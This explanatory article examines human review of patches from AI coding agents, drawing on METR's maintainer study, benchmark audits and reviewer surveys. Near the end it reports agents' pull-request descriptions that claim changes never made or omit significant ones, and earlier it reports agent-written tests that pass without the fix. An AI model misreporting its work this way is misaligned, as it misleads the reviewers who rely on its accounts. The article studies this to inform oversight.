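# Human review of patches written by AI coding and security agents

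## What a reviewer approves

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it becomes part of the program. The author was nearly always a person until recently, but is now often a coding agent, an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. Someone types a request and, minutes later, gets a proposed change to accept or refuse. Security teams use similar systems, called security agents, to look for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit), write fixes for them or handle alerts from monitoring software. Those fixes normally reach a reviewer the same way as any other change.

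### From request to release

In an invented example, an online shop has a program that produces a monthly report on its customers. One column gives each customer's average order value, which the program calculates by dividing total spending by the number of orders. One month the program crashes because a customer has opened an account but bought nothing, so it tries to divide by zero. An employee describes the crash in a ticket and assigns the ticket to a coding agent.

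The agent works on its own copy of the code. It finds the line that failed and edits two files. The result is a patch, a proposed set of edits to existing code, which programmers read as lines removed and lines added. This one only adds lines, and plus signs mark them:

```
 def average_order(total, count):
+    if count == 0:
+        return 0
     return total / count

+def test_customer_without_orders():
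+    assert average_order(0, 0) == 0
```

If the customer has no orders, the function now gives zero as the average; otherwise it divides as before. The last two lines are a test, which runs the function on a known case and reports an error if the result isn't the expected one.

The agent saves its edits as a commit (a labelled step in the project's history) and opens a pull request, which submits the patch and a description for others to review before the patch is added to the project. This starts automated checks, often called continuous integration (CI). A server builds the program, runs all the project's tests along with the new one, and looks for violations of the team's style rules, and the patch passes every check.

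A person then reviews the patch, usually a colleague in a company or, in an open-source project, a maintainer, who has the authority and responsibility to accept or refuse changes. The reviewer can comment on single lines, request changes, close the pull request or approve it. After approval, someone merges the patch into the project's main code, and the team deploys the new version to the machines that run the shop. If problems follow, the team can revert the change, which undoes the merge.

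### The four assertions of an approval

Projects word their rules differently, but a reviewer who approves a patch generally vouches that it does what someone asked for, that it harms nothing else, that other people can maintain it, and that somebody will take responsibility for it. The two added lines above make each of these harder to vouch for.

The report no longer crashes, so the patch seems to do what the ticket requested. The automated checks are decent evidence of that, but weaker than they look, because the agent wrote the new test and based it on its own assumption that zero is the right answer. If the agent had chosen another value, it would presumably have written a test for that value, and the checks would still have passed.

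Whether the patch harms anything else depends on what other code calls the function. Suppose the shop's marketing program also calls it, to send a voucher to every customer whose average order is below ten euros. The programmer who wrote the marketing program knew about the division error and made the program skip any customer who triggers it. After the patch, the function returns zero instead of an error, so every customer with no orders gets a voucher. No test fails, because nobody wrote a test for vouchers and customers with no orders. A reviewer catches this only by checking where else the code calls the function.

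Reviewing a patch for maintenance means judging whether future readers will understand it and its output. For example, if a patch makes a report show zero for a customer who bought nothing, someone reading the report next year won't be able to tell that customer from one whose orders were all free. A "no value" marker would distinguish the two. The automated checks pass either way, so a reviewer has to decide whether the zero is acceptable, and might reasonably decide that it is.

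A reviewer who approves a change also shares responsibility for it. When the vouchers go out on a Saturday night, someone must trace the cause, revert the patch and explain the bill to the finance department. An agent can help trace the cause and revert the patch, but it cannot take responsibility. The author and reviewer share responsibility for human-written code, while responsibility for an agent's code falls on the person who assigned the ticket and the person who approved the result. If they are the same person, nobody has reviewed the patch independently.

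### Approving a patch and approving an action

Many coding agents also stop before certain commands and wait for a person's permission. In the example, the agent might propose to reproduce the crash by running the report against the live customer database. The user sees the command in a box and clicks "allow" or "deny".

Approving a command while an agent is working differs from approving its finished patch. A reviewer can spend an hour on a patch, test it on a copy or show it to a colleague, and the live system doesn't change before the merge. A command runs as soon as the reviewer approves it. Its effects also depend on facts that its text doesn't show, such as which database the settings point to and what permissions the agent's account has. Reverting a patch restores the old code, but it can't restore a deleted table or recall customer records already sent to an outside server.

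Approving a patch and approving what the agent did to produce it are separate decisions. A patch that adds two lines would look the same whether the agent worked on made-up test data or read forty thousand customer records, so someone who reads only the patch knows very little about how the agent produced it.

A reviewer who approves a patch is sometimes approving an action as well as code. For example, a patch may contain a script that deletes old records as soon as the team deploys it, and some teams deploy every merge automatically. The reviewer then has to ask what the script will affect and whether anyone could undo it.

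In an October 2026 study of its own staff, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* That includes waiting for instructions, decisions and feedback as well as approvals, so the figure does not isolate review. It also does not show that people approve in haste, since an agent can be left waiting with little harm while its user does something else. The share of interactive AI sessions that went into setting up, directing and supervising AI systems is more informative. In the same study, it rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

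### What a reviewer knows about the author

Reviewers of human code usually consider who wrote it. They read a two-line change quickly if it comes from the colleague who has looked after the shop's reports for six years, and more slowly if it comes from a new hire. That is sensible, because a record of good changes is evidence about the next one.

An agent's record is poorer evidence than a human contributor's. Vendors replace the model behind a product every few months, and the new model may not share the old one's habits. Agents also differ from one another, so a reviewer learns more from knowing which agent wrote a patch than from knowing only that an AI did. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by humans, all from public projects on GitHub. Copilot, Devin and Cursor produced consistently small, local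 edits, while Claude Code and OpenAI Codex ranged more widely.

In the same study, Ogenrwot and Businge compared agents' pull requests with humans' using Cliff's delta. This measure pairs every agent pull request with every human one, finds the share of pairs in which each side is larger, and subtracts one share from the other. A value of 0 means that neither group tends to be larger, and 1 means that one group is larger in every pair. Human pull requests tended to touch more files (0.45), delete more lines (0.45) and contain more commits (0.54), while the gap in lines added was smaller (0.28). Small patches are easier to read, which counts in the agents' favour. But the sample includes only merged pull requests, so it leaves out any that maintainers refused.

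The agents' pull requests contained 440,295 commits, an average of about 18 each, against fewer than 5 each for the humans, which is the reverse of the pattern for typical pull requests. A minority of agent pull requests with very many commits could explain both results, but Ogenrwot and Businge do not discuss the discrepancy. They suggest that reviewers use commit count and files touched as early signs of how far a change reaches, but acknowledge that nobody has yet linked either one to actual defects. Based on these numbers, files touched seems the safer of the two.

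An agent's knowledge of the subsystem is harder to compare with a long-serving colleague's. The colleague knows about the vouchers because she was there the last time they went wrong. An agent can search the whole codebase for other uses of the function, possibly more thoroughly than she would, but it cannot find anything the team never wrote down, such as the fact that the finance department has always read a zero in that column as "refunded".

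A reviewer can also ask the author why the patch uses zero instead of "no value". A human author can often recall the alternatives and why she rejected them. An agent will also answer, usually fluently, but it generates the answer when asked, from the patch and whatever remains of the session. It can easily write a plausible case for zero whether or not that reasoning led to the choice, so the reviewer does better to treat the answer as a claim to check against the code.

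Agents' written descriptions deserve similar treatment, even though they scored slightly higher than people's on all four measures that Ogenrwot and Businge applied. Two of the measures are based on the words that a description and its edits share. The other two compare meaning. A language model turns each description and each set of edits into a list of numbers, and the score is how closely the two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as a perfect match. With a model called CodeBERT, the median was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for humans. By this measure, agents describe their edits about as faithfully as people do, but nearly every description scored high, and even the lowest human score was 0.63, so the scores do little to distinguish a careful description from a vague one. Ogenrwot and Businge also point out that the scores do not measure code quality or the reviewer's understanding.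 "Return 0 when a customer has no orders" would match the shop's patch very well, but it leaves out the only thing worth asking about. A survey of 239 reviewers, discussed below, gives a better idea of what people need to understand a change.

### How much code agents write

This matters more when agents write a large share of the code, and the largest AI companies report that AI writes most of theirs. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic stated in its October filing for a stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Over the three months to the end of September, the daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing.

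Anthropic reported these numbers itself, and they favor a coding agent that it sells. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a bundle of edits, and did not say how much of Claude's code goes into use without human changes. The article also reports that Anthropic acknowledged that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

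In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that 75% of new code at Google was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn, as reported by Kanchwala (2026) in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*. Google's figure specifies an engineer's approval, whereas Anthropic's 90% refers to contributions, and it is unclear what counts as a contribution. Either figure could include or exclude a line that an AI drafts and an engineer then rewrites. The two percentages are therefore not directly comparable.

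By October Pichai himself was calling the percentage "meaningless", saying that AI now influences every part of the code Google touches, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He instead reported that in the four weeks after Google launched Argon, its newest Gemini model, engineers submitted 30% more changes, and rollbacks (Google's word for reverts) fell by a third.

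The rollback statistic is more interesting for review, since a rollback reverses a change that somebody approved. But it is limited evidence. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* notes that the figures do not show how much of the improvement came from AI or whether it will last. Four weeks is also a short time in which to find mistakes; the shop's voucher problem, for example, would go unnoticed until the next mailing.

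Anthropic's figure of 45 times implies the largest increase in reviewers' work, though it is vague. Someone who spent ten minutes a day in 2024 reading one colleague's code would need seven and a half hours to read 45 times as much at the same pace, and few people have that much time. One Anthropic team sorts changes by risk to decide which ones a person reads. Any team could take the easier option of skimming whatever passes the automated checks, but that is safe only to the extent that a maintainer would have accepted the patches that pass.

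## Patches that passed the tests and failed maintainers' review

Maintainers accept far fewer AI-written patches than pass the tests, at least from the models of 2024 and 2025. The main evidence is METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, showed four open-source maintainers 296 patches written by agents and asked whether they would merge them. Most of the patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that AI companies regularly cited to show how well their models code. After adjusting for how often the same maintainers refuse good human work, METR concluded that maintainers would refuse about half of the passing patches.

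### How the benchmark grades a patch

Each problem in SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, is based on a real issue (a bug report or feature request) that a person resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch. An automated grader then runs two sets of tests on the patched code, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Those in the second set pass both before and after a correct fix, so they check whether the patch broke other parts of the program. The agent never sees the tests, and its patch must pass all of them.

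For the shop's crashing report, the first set would test a customer with no orders, and the second would check that the averages for all other customers are still correct.

Some SWE-bench problems were unfair because the issue was vague or a correct fix could fail the tests. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the original problems, with three engineers on each, and released the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) presents this set as a more reliable measure of whether models can solve real software issues.

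This grader is stricter in one respect than the checks on an ordinary pull request, because someone other than the agent wrote the tests and some of them must fail without the fix. Agents' own tests often pass even without the fix. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and found that in 17 of 28 merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code. This is partly to be expected, since slow code usually gives the right answer, but such tests don't show that the fix made the code faster.

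### The blind review

METR took the patches from earlier benchmark runs by Epoch AI, another research organisation, with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. It then recruited four maintainers by cold email, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems come from these three projects, and the models' pass rates on those 95 were close to their rates on the full set.

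The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects that matched the code at the time of each issue. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any refusal, and estimated the patch's progress towards being mergeable. METR mixed in human patches and did not reveal who had written each one. METR acknowledges that the blinding was imperfect, because a maintainer might remember a human patch that the project had merged or recognise an agent's style. Since the reviewers saw the same issue several times with different patches, METR checked whether they grew harsher or more lenient with repetition, and found no sign of either.

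### Allowing for noisy reviewers

Competent maintainers can disagree about the same patch, or change their minds about it later. To measure this, METR resubmitted 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treats that figure as the best score anyone could expect and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets a corrected score of 50%. The automated grader's scores need no correction because the human patches all pass it.

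Before the correction, the models scored an average of 34.9 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the grader. Afterwards the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7 (a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance if METR drew different samples). The gap is about nine times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

METR's counts show roughly how these numbers fit together. The five models made 95 attempts each, 475 in total, and about 265 of the patches, or 56%, passed the grader. The maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 points lower, at about 21%. Dividing that by 0.68, because maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, gives 31%, which is 25 points below the grader's 56% and close to METR's own figure. For a reviewer looking at a passing patch, it is more useful to know that maintainers accepted about 37% of the agents' passing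 patches, against 68% of the human ones.

The 68% is uncertain because it is based on only 47 patches, and METR's error estimate doesn't include that uncertainty. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected gap between roughly 18 and 30 points. The 68% would be too high if the maintainers recognised some of the human patches, and the real gap would then be smaller than 24 points, but neither problem comes close to eliminating the gap.

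When METR repeated the analysis with a lower bar, counting any patch that a maintainer judged more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the agents' scores were still about half of the grader's. Objections to finishing touches therefore don't seem to explain the gap, although they must account for many of the refusals of human patches, which maintainers judged to be 90% of the way to mergeable on average.

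The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so it is unclear whether the larger gap reflects the project's standards or the reviewer's own.

### Why maintainers refused

Maintainers could give one of three main reasons for refusing a patch. The most serious was core functionality, meaning the patch did not resolve the issue or had bugs of its own. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals to this. These cases are the most damaging for anyone who relies on tests, because the patches had all passed them.

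METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier, smaller study of patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shows how a flawed patch could pass tests. One task was to make Hypothesis, a Python library that generates inputs for tests, handle type aliases, which are new names for existing kinds of data, such as "Point" for a pair of numbers. The agent's patch looked up what the alias stood for and generated inputs of that kind, but it ignored any special instructions a user had given the library for generating a "Point". The patch failed because the human author had written tests for this case. Without those tests, it would have passed with the bug.

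Maintainers seldom gave the second reason, that a patch broke other code, as the shop's patch did with the vouchers. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of Azul, which makes a Java platform, said this suggests that passing patches generally work for the project. He may be right, since half of the grader's purpose is to catch such damage. But METR's maintainers couldn't run the projects' tests and had to find breakages by reading the code, so they may have missed some.

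The last reason, code quality, covers patches that are wordy or ignore the project's conventions. The earlier study gives a clear example from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library. The task was to write a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that a family emoji counts as one character although the computer stores it as several. METR judged that the agent's function did the same as the human one, which came with 26 thorough tests. But the agent had written its own code to count characters when the project already had a function for that, and had added unnecessary checks. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix the pull request.

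Ritter regards such refusals as partly a matter of opinion, and METR's maintainers turned down 32% of merged human patches, which supports his view. But the duplicated counting is more than a matter of taste, because whoever next corrects how the project counts characters will have to know to do it in two places.

Sometimes neither the issue nor the tests specify how the code should behave. Another stdlib-js task asked for a function that applies an operation to every item in a list. The agent's version skipped empty slots and returned the list at the end, while the human version did neither. No test covered the difference, and METR's own reviewer couldn't say which behaviour was correct. As with the shop's zero, a person first has to notice that there is a decision to make.

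The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from failing the tests to failing on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but reviewers of a better agent's patches probably spend less time on code that plainly doesn't work and more on judgement calls.

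The earlier study's overall result was worse. The agent attempted 18 tasks and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, but METR found none of the 15 patches it reviewed fit to merge. Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, and METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each of the four, on tasks that had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours. METR's staff reviewed the patches instead of the projects' maintainers, and they scored no human patches for comparison. Stricter reviewing could therefore partly explain why no patches were found fit to merge, so the 2026 study deserves more weight.

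### How far the result carries

The agents in the 2026 study had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. METR says its result does not show a limit on what the models can do, and it expects better instructions to remove many of the quality problems. The earlier study gives some reason to doubt this. METR had told that agent to run the project's style checks, and three of its four passing patches still had problems with formatting or type declarations. But that study tested a single model from early 2025 with basic tools. Reviewers usually have to judge a first attempt, so METR's rates are relevant to whether to approve a patch as it stands. They are little help in predicting whether the agent could fix it after a comment or two.

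Two other conditions bias the study's results in opposite directions. METR couldn't run continuous integration on such old versions of the projects, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader. In normal work, a style checker would have caught some of the quality problems and the agent could have fixed them before a person saw the patch, so the study is too hard on agents in this respect. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones. In the earlier study, where tests did count, all four passing patches had inadequate tests. Maintainers who insisted on tests might have rejected many more patches, and the study doesn't show whether this effect is larger than that of the missing checks.

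The study's age is a bigger limitation, since its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from September 2025. METR found that maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's scores, but with a standard error of 5.5. When it kept only the models that led the field on release, the gap fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. A LessWrong post, *Are LLMs not getting better*, examines which trend line, if any, best fits the merge rates, but five data points are too few to determine that.

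Joel Becker, one of the study's four researchers, doesn't expect the shortfall to last. According to The Decoder, he thinks capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold shortfall would close quickly. The study estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes by the grader's standard and about 8 by the maintainers'. At Becker's pace, the maintainers' figure would reach 50 minutes in roughly 8 to 16 months, between mid-2026 and early 2027. These estimates are rough because the benchmark has few long tasks and METR had to extrapolate.

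Even if Becker is right, this helps reviewers less than it seems. By the time maintainers accept half of an agent's patches for 50-minute tasks, people will be giving it tasks that take several hours, and the tests for those may overstate the quality of its work just as much. The gap between passing the tests and being acceptable to maintainers can therefore persist even as models improve quickly.

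### Correct patches that fail

Tests can also reject correct patches. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which means at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that share at 5% to 10%.

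The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required one particular way of writing the solution. One issue asked for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show more information in the diagrams it draws. The human fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests load by name. The issue doesn't mention that name, so an agent that solved the problem using a different one failed before any tests ran. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, a pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues, but the problem description covered only one of them, while the tests checked all three.

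OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that dropping the benchmark may benefit OpenAI, since leaked answers can inflate its rivals' scores. However, anyone can inspect the faulty tests. If the models in METR's study had also memorised fixes, their patches would have looked more like the ones the projects merged, and METR's acceptance rates would be too high.

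OpenAI's audit conflicts with METR's assumption that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the grader. METR had maintainers check 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found one issue where the grader had rejected valid work. OpenAI found far more such cases, but it looked among problems that a strong model kept failing. METR's 31 patches were not a random sample either. If METR's assumption is wrong, it undercounted acceptable patches among those that failed. The 37% acceptance rate for passing patches is unaffected, because it excludes failed patches.

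The February audit started from failures, so it was bound to find tests that were too strict. A later audit looked for tests that were too strict or too lenient in SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while an AI-assisted review found 200. OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Many of the tests were again too strict. But for 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The AI-assisted review put that figure at 4.1%, perhaps because missing tests are harder to spot than unfair ones.

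When a patch fails its tests, a maintainer can judge the result better than an automated grader because she can read the error. She can tell an error about a function that nobody asked for from a wrong average. A patch that wrongly passes gives her no error to read, so a wrong pass is more dangerous than a wrong failure when she is deciding whether to merge.

### Models released in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's blind review with models from 2026. The closest equivalent is Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark published in late October and meant to measure whether a patch is good enough to merge. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the previous version combined hidden tests with a maintainer's criteria for correct behaviour, damage to existing functions, style and the project's conventions. Cognition says the new version uses larger tasks and stricter criteria,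 and includes security patches. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%.

FrontierCode gives zero to a patch that fails an essential criterion and partial credit to any other patch for the criteria it meets, so a score of 45.5% does not mean that a maintainer would merge 45.5% of the patches. METR's study had maintainers review each patch without knowing its author, and FrontierCode does not. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents. It claimed in *Introducing FrontierCode* that the benchmark's first version wrongly passed bad patches 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, but that is its own measurement. Even so, the leading models of autumn 2026 lose more than half of the available points when maintainers write the criteria, so passing tests is probably still not enough to justify a merge.

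## What reviewers need to understand a change

If passing tests are not enough to approve an agent's patch, reviewers need another basis for the decision. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners from 31 countries what they rely on. Each respondent answered matched questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests written mostly by AI systems. Most respondents (78.2%) had reviewed at least ten pull requests written mostly by AI, and 49.4% had reviewed more than 40.

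### What reviewers say they require

Most respondents (64.9%) initially trusted AI-written code less than human-written code, while 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted AI-written code more. Neither years of programming nor years of reviewing predicted who would be more suspicious of AI-written code.

Respondents also consider different factors when judging human-written and AI-written pull requests. For human-written ones, 77.9% consider the author's track record and 72.5% the author's familiarity with the part of the program being changed. For AI-written ones, 57.5% consider the expertise of the person who prompted the agent, and only 32.3% the reputation of the tool. The size of the change influences 57.7% of respondents when an AI wrote it, compared with 45.0% when a person did.

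The table gives respondents' main answers to two questions about approving a change. The first was what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough. The second was what they usually do when part of a change is probably fine but they can't verify it in the time they have.

| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| **Enough to approve** | | |
| Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
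| The reviewer can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Someone has explained the change | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| **If doubt remains** | | |
| Block approval until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |

A critical case is an input where a mistake would matter, such as the customer with no orders. When code is written by an AI, reasoning through critical cases replaces tests as reviewers' most common basis for approval. Of the 239 respondents, 44 switched from tests to their own reasoning when the author was an AI, and six switched the other way. About half gave the same answer for human and AI authors.

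Respondents use tests more on AI-written code than on human-written code. When verifying complicated logic, 65.0% run or inspect tests if an AI wrote it, compared with 52.1% if a person did. They seem to use tests to investigate the code and are less willing to take a test's existence as proof. That fits the shop's patch, where the agent's test confirms its own assumption about zero.

More respondents say that reasoning is what convinces them when the logic is AI-written than when it is human-written, yet fewer step through AI-written logic in their heads (46.2%, against 56.4% for human-written logic). The first question asked for the deciding factor, and the second asked for every method they use. Perhaps respondents reason about AI-written code while running the program, or by rewriting part of the code, which 20.5% do for AI-written logic and 11.1% for human-written logic.

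*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found similar caution when it asked reviewers how willing they were to accept changes without further explanation once automated checks had passed. The gap between AI-written and human-written changes was largest for refactors, which are meant to reorganise code without changing what it does. For these, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI-written version and 21 were more willing. For added tests, 81 were less willing and 39 were more willing. Automated checks can confirm that a refactor has left behaviour unchanged only where tests cover that behaviour.

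Both surveys probably exaggerate the effect of authorship. They always asked about the human-written change first, which encourages respondents to draw a contrast when they answer the second question. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, the second question also mentioned additional human explanation, so the paper treats the differences it found as upper limits. Above all, both surveys rely on reviewers' own accounts of what they do.

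### Stated standards and measured decisions

Experiments give much less evidence that reviewers treat code differently because of an "AI" label. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 developers reviewed a set of changes that included a proposed revision, which is a small edit suggested in reply to a reviewer's comment. They could accept or reject the revision. The experiment varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the revision was labeled as written by a person or an AI, and whether the revision was correct.

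The label had no statistically supported effect on participants' decisions, but complexity did: they accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. There was also no statistical support for the label changing the effect of complexity. Labels may still matter, because an experiment can miss a small effect, and a one-click revision is a much smaller decision than a whole patch. But the results suggest that a reviewer who resolves to be strict with AI-written code can still let an error through if the code is hard to follow.

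A second experiment on labels had a similar result. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), each participant rated four pieces of code, three with planted bugs. The experiment randomly varied the job title of the code's author, from a junior grade to principal engineer, and whether the author had used AI. The job title biased the ratings, but disclosing AI use did not.

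An older, smaller experiment found that disclosing AI authorship helps. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tracked the eyes of 28 students as they checked and repaired code from a language model. Students who knew its source searched the code more thoroughly and repaired it better, but had a higher mental workload. However, all the students had to find and fix faults, so they had little opportunity to approve code without examining it. They also took part when AI-written code was less routine. Either difference could explain why disclosure helped in this experiment but not in the larger one.

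Records of real reviews are mixed. LeadDev describes a year-long study of 3.52 million changes at an unnamed technology company, in which AI-written changes drew 1.92 times as many review discussions that blocked a merge. But Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that many agent pull requests on GitHub get no human review comments. They count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, although someone may have read it carefully and approved it without commenting, and they don't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

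These results are compatible if reviewers respond mainly to the code. The surveys asked about AI-written pull requests as respondents usually see them, faults included, while the experiments changed only the label. METR's maintainers, who weren't told who had written each patch, still accepted the agents' passing patches far less often than the human-written ones. Reviewers can therefore reject more of the agents' work without being prejudiced against it. They can also believe they hold AI to a higher standard even though the label does little to make them read more carefully. Complex code is a better-supported reason to review slowly than AI authorship. Short changes can be complex too, since a two-line edit to a tangled function can be very hard to judge.

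### Code outside the patch

Some faults are invisible in the patch because they depend on code elsewhere in the project. One is duplication, which METR's reviewers found when an agent wrote its own character counter even though stdlib-js already had one. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common duplication is by looking for functions that do the same job as an existing function but are written differently, which a simple text search would miss.

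Huang and colleagues measured similarity between functions much as Ogenrwot and Businge did between descriptions and edits, by comparing lists of numbers from a model. For each new function in a pull request, they found the most similar function already in the project. The pull request's score is the highest of these similarities, because one serious duplicate is enough to cause trouble later. If a pull request adds three functions whose closest matches score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, it gets 0.8.

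Across 617 pull requests to a single Python project, crewAI, the average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for humans. The score measures resemblance, and nobody confirmed that the matching functions did the same job, so 0.29 doesn't mean that 29% of the agents' code was duplicated. The comparison is also rough because a pull request with many new functions has more chances of a high score. Huang and colleagues don't explain how they score a pull request with no new functions. If it gets zero, the averages partly reflect how often each group adds functions. The result is a reason to look for duplicates in agents' patches, but not a reliable estimate of how many there are.

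Huang and colleagues also ran reviewers' comments, from a larger set of 3,858 pull requests to Python projects, through a program that classifies emotions. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while those on human pull requests showed more anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code lowers reviewers' guard. Their data can't establish this, because they didn't check whether reviewers noticed the duplicates or approved them. The classifier also learned from general English, and people may see no point in getting angry at a program. In Rahman's survey, 158 respondents described AI-written changes as harder to approve, and 27.2% of them mentioned needless complexity or duplication. Many reviewers therefore know about the problem.

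Reviewers sometimes direct an agent to code it has overlooked. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 GitHub projects. In 6.5% of the comments, the reviewer named something already in the project that the pull request had not touched. One comment read, in full, "Use rootedParentOf util function", and that function was in a file outside the patch.

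The true share is probably higher. Farrag matched names automatically, and in a check of 600 comments, this method found only 59.3% of such references on agents' pull requests, while 81.6% of those it found were correct. Adjusting for both errors gives a share of roughly 9%. That estimate still excludes reviewers who search the project, find no problem and approve the patch without mentioning the search.

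Reviewers refer to outside code more often in larger projects, with the odds rising by a factor of 1.35 for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. The pattern is similar for human-written pull requests in the same projects, and Farrag found no robust difference between agents and people. He also expected project members to name outside code more often than other reviewers, but they didn't. GitHub's record of membership is crude, but the result leaves open the possibility that a newcomer with a good search tool can do much of this work.

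### Descriptions that do not match the code

A reviewer could save time by reading the agent's description and checking only the code it mentions. This works if the description is accurate and complete. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found serious mismatches between description and code in 406 (1.7%) of 23,247 pull requests by five agents.

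The researchers scored each description from 0 to 1 using three checks: whether the pull request changed the types of file the description mentions (40% of the score), whether the description's length suited the amount of code (30%), and whether its wording suited the type of task (30%). If an agent claimed to have added tests, for example, the first check was for test files. A score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch. On 600 pull requests that two of the researchers labelled by hand, 74% of those flagged were real mismatches, but the method missed 45% of all real mismatches. The true rate of serious mismatches is therefore probably above 1.7%.

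More importantly, none of the three signs tests whether the code behaves as the description claims, so a description of the shop's patch could also score well here without mentioning the vouchers. The low rate is good evidence that crude errors are rare, such as claiming to have added tests that don't exist, but much weaker evidence about the subtler errors reviewers worry about.

Gong and colleagues then sorted 432 wholly or partly misleading descriptions by type. In 45.4%, the agent claimed changes it hadn't made. Reviewers can easily catch these because they look for the change and don't find it. In another 22.0%, the description left out significant changes, which is worse for anyone who reads only the parts of the patch it mentions. Omissions were the most common type in refactors, at 40.5%, which partly justifies reviewers' reluctance to accept refactors without explanation.

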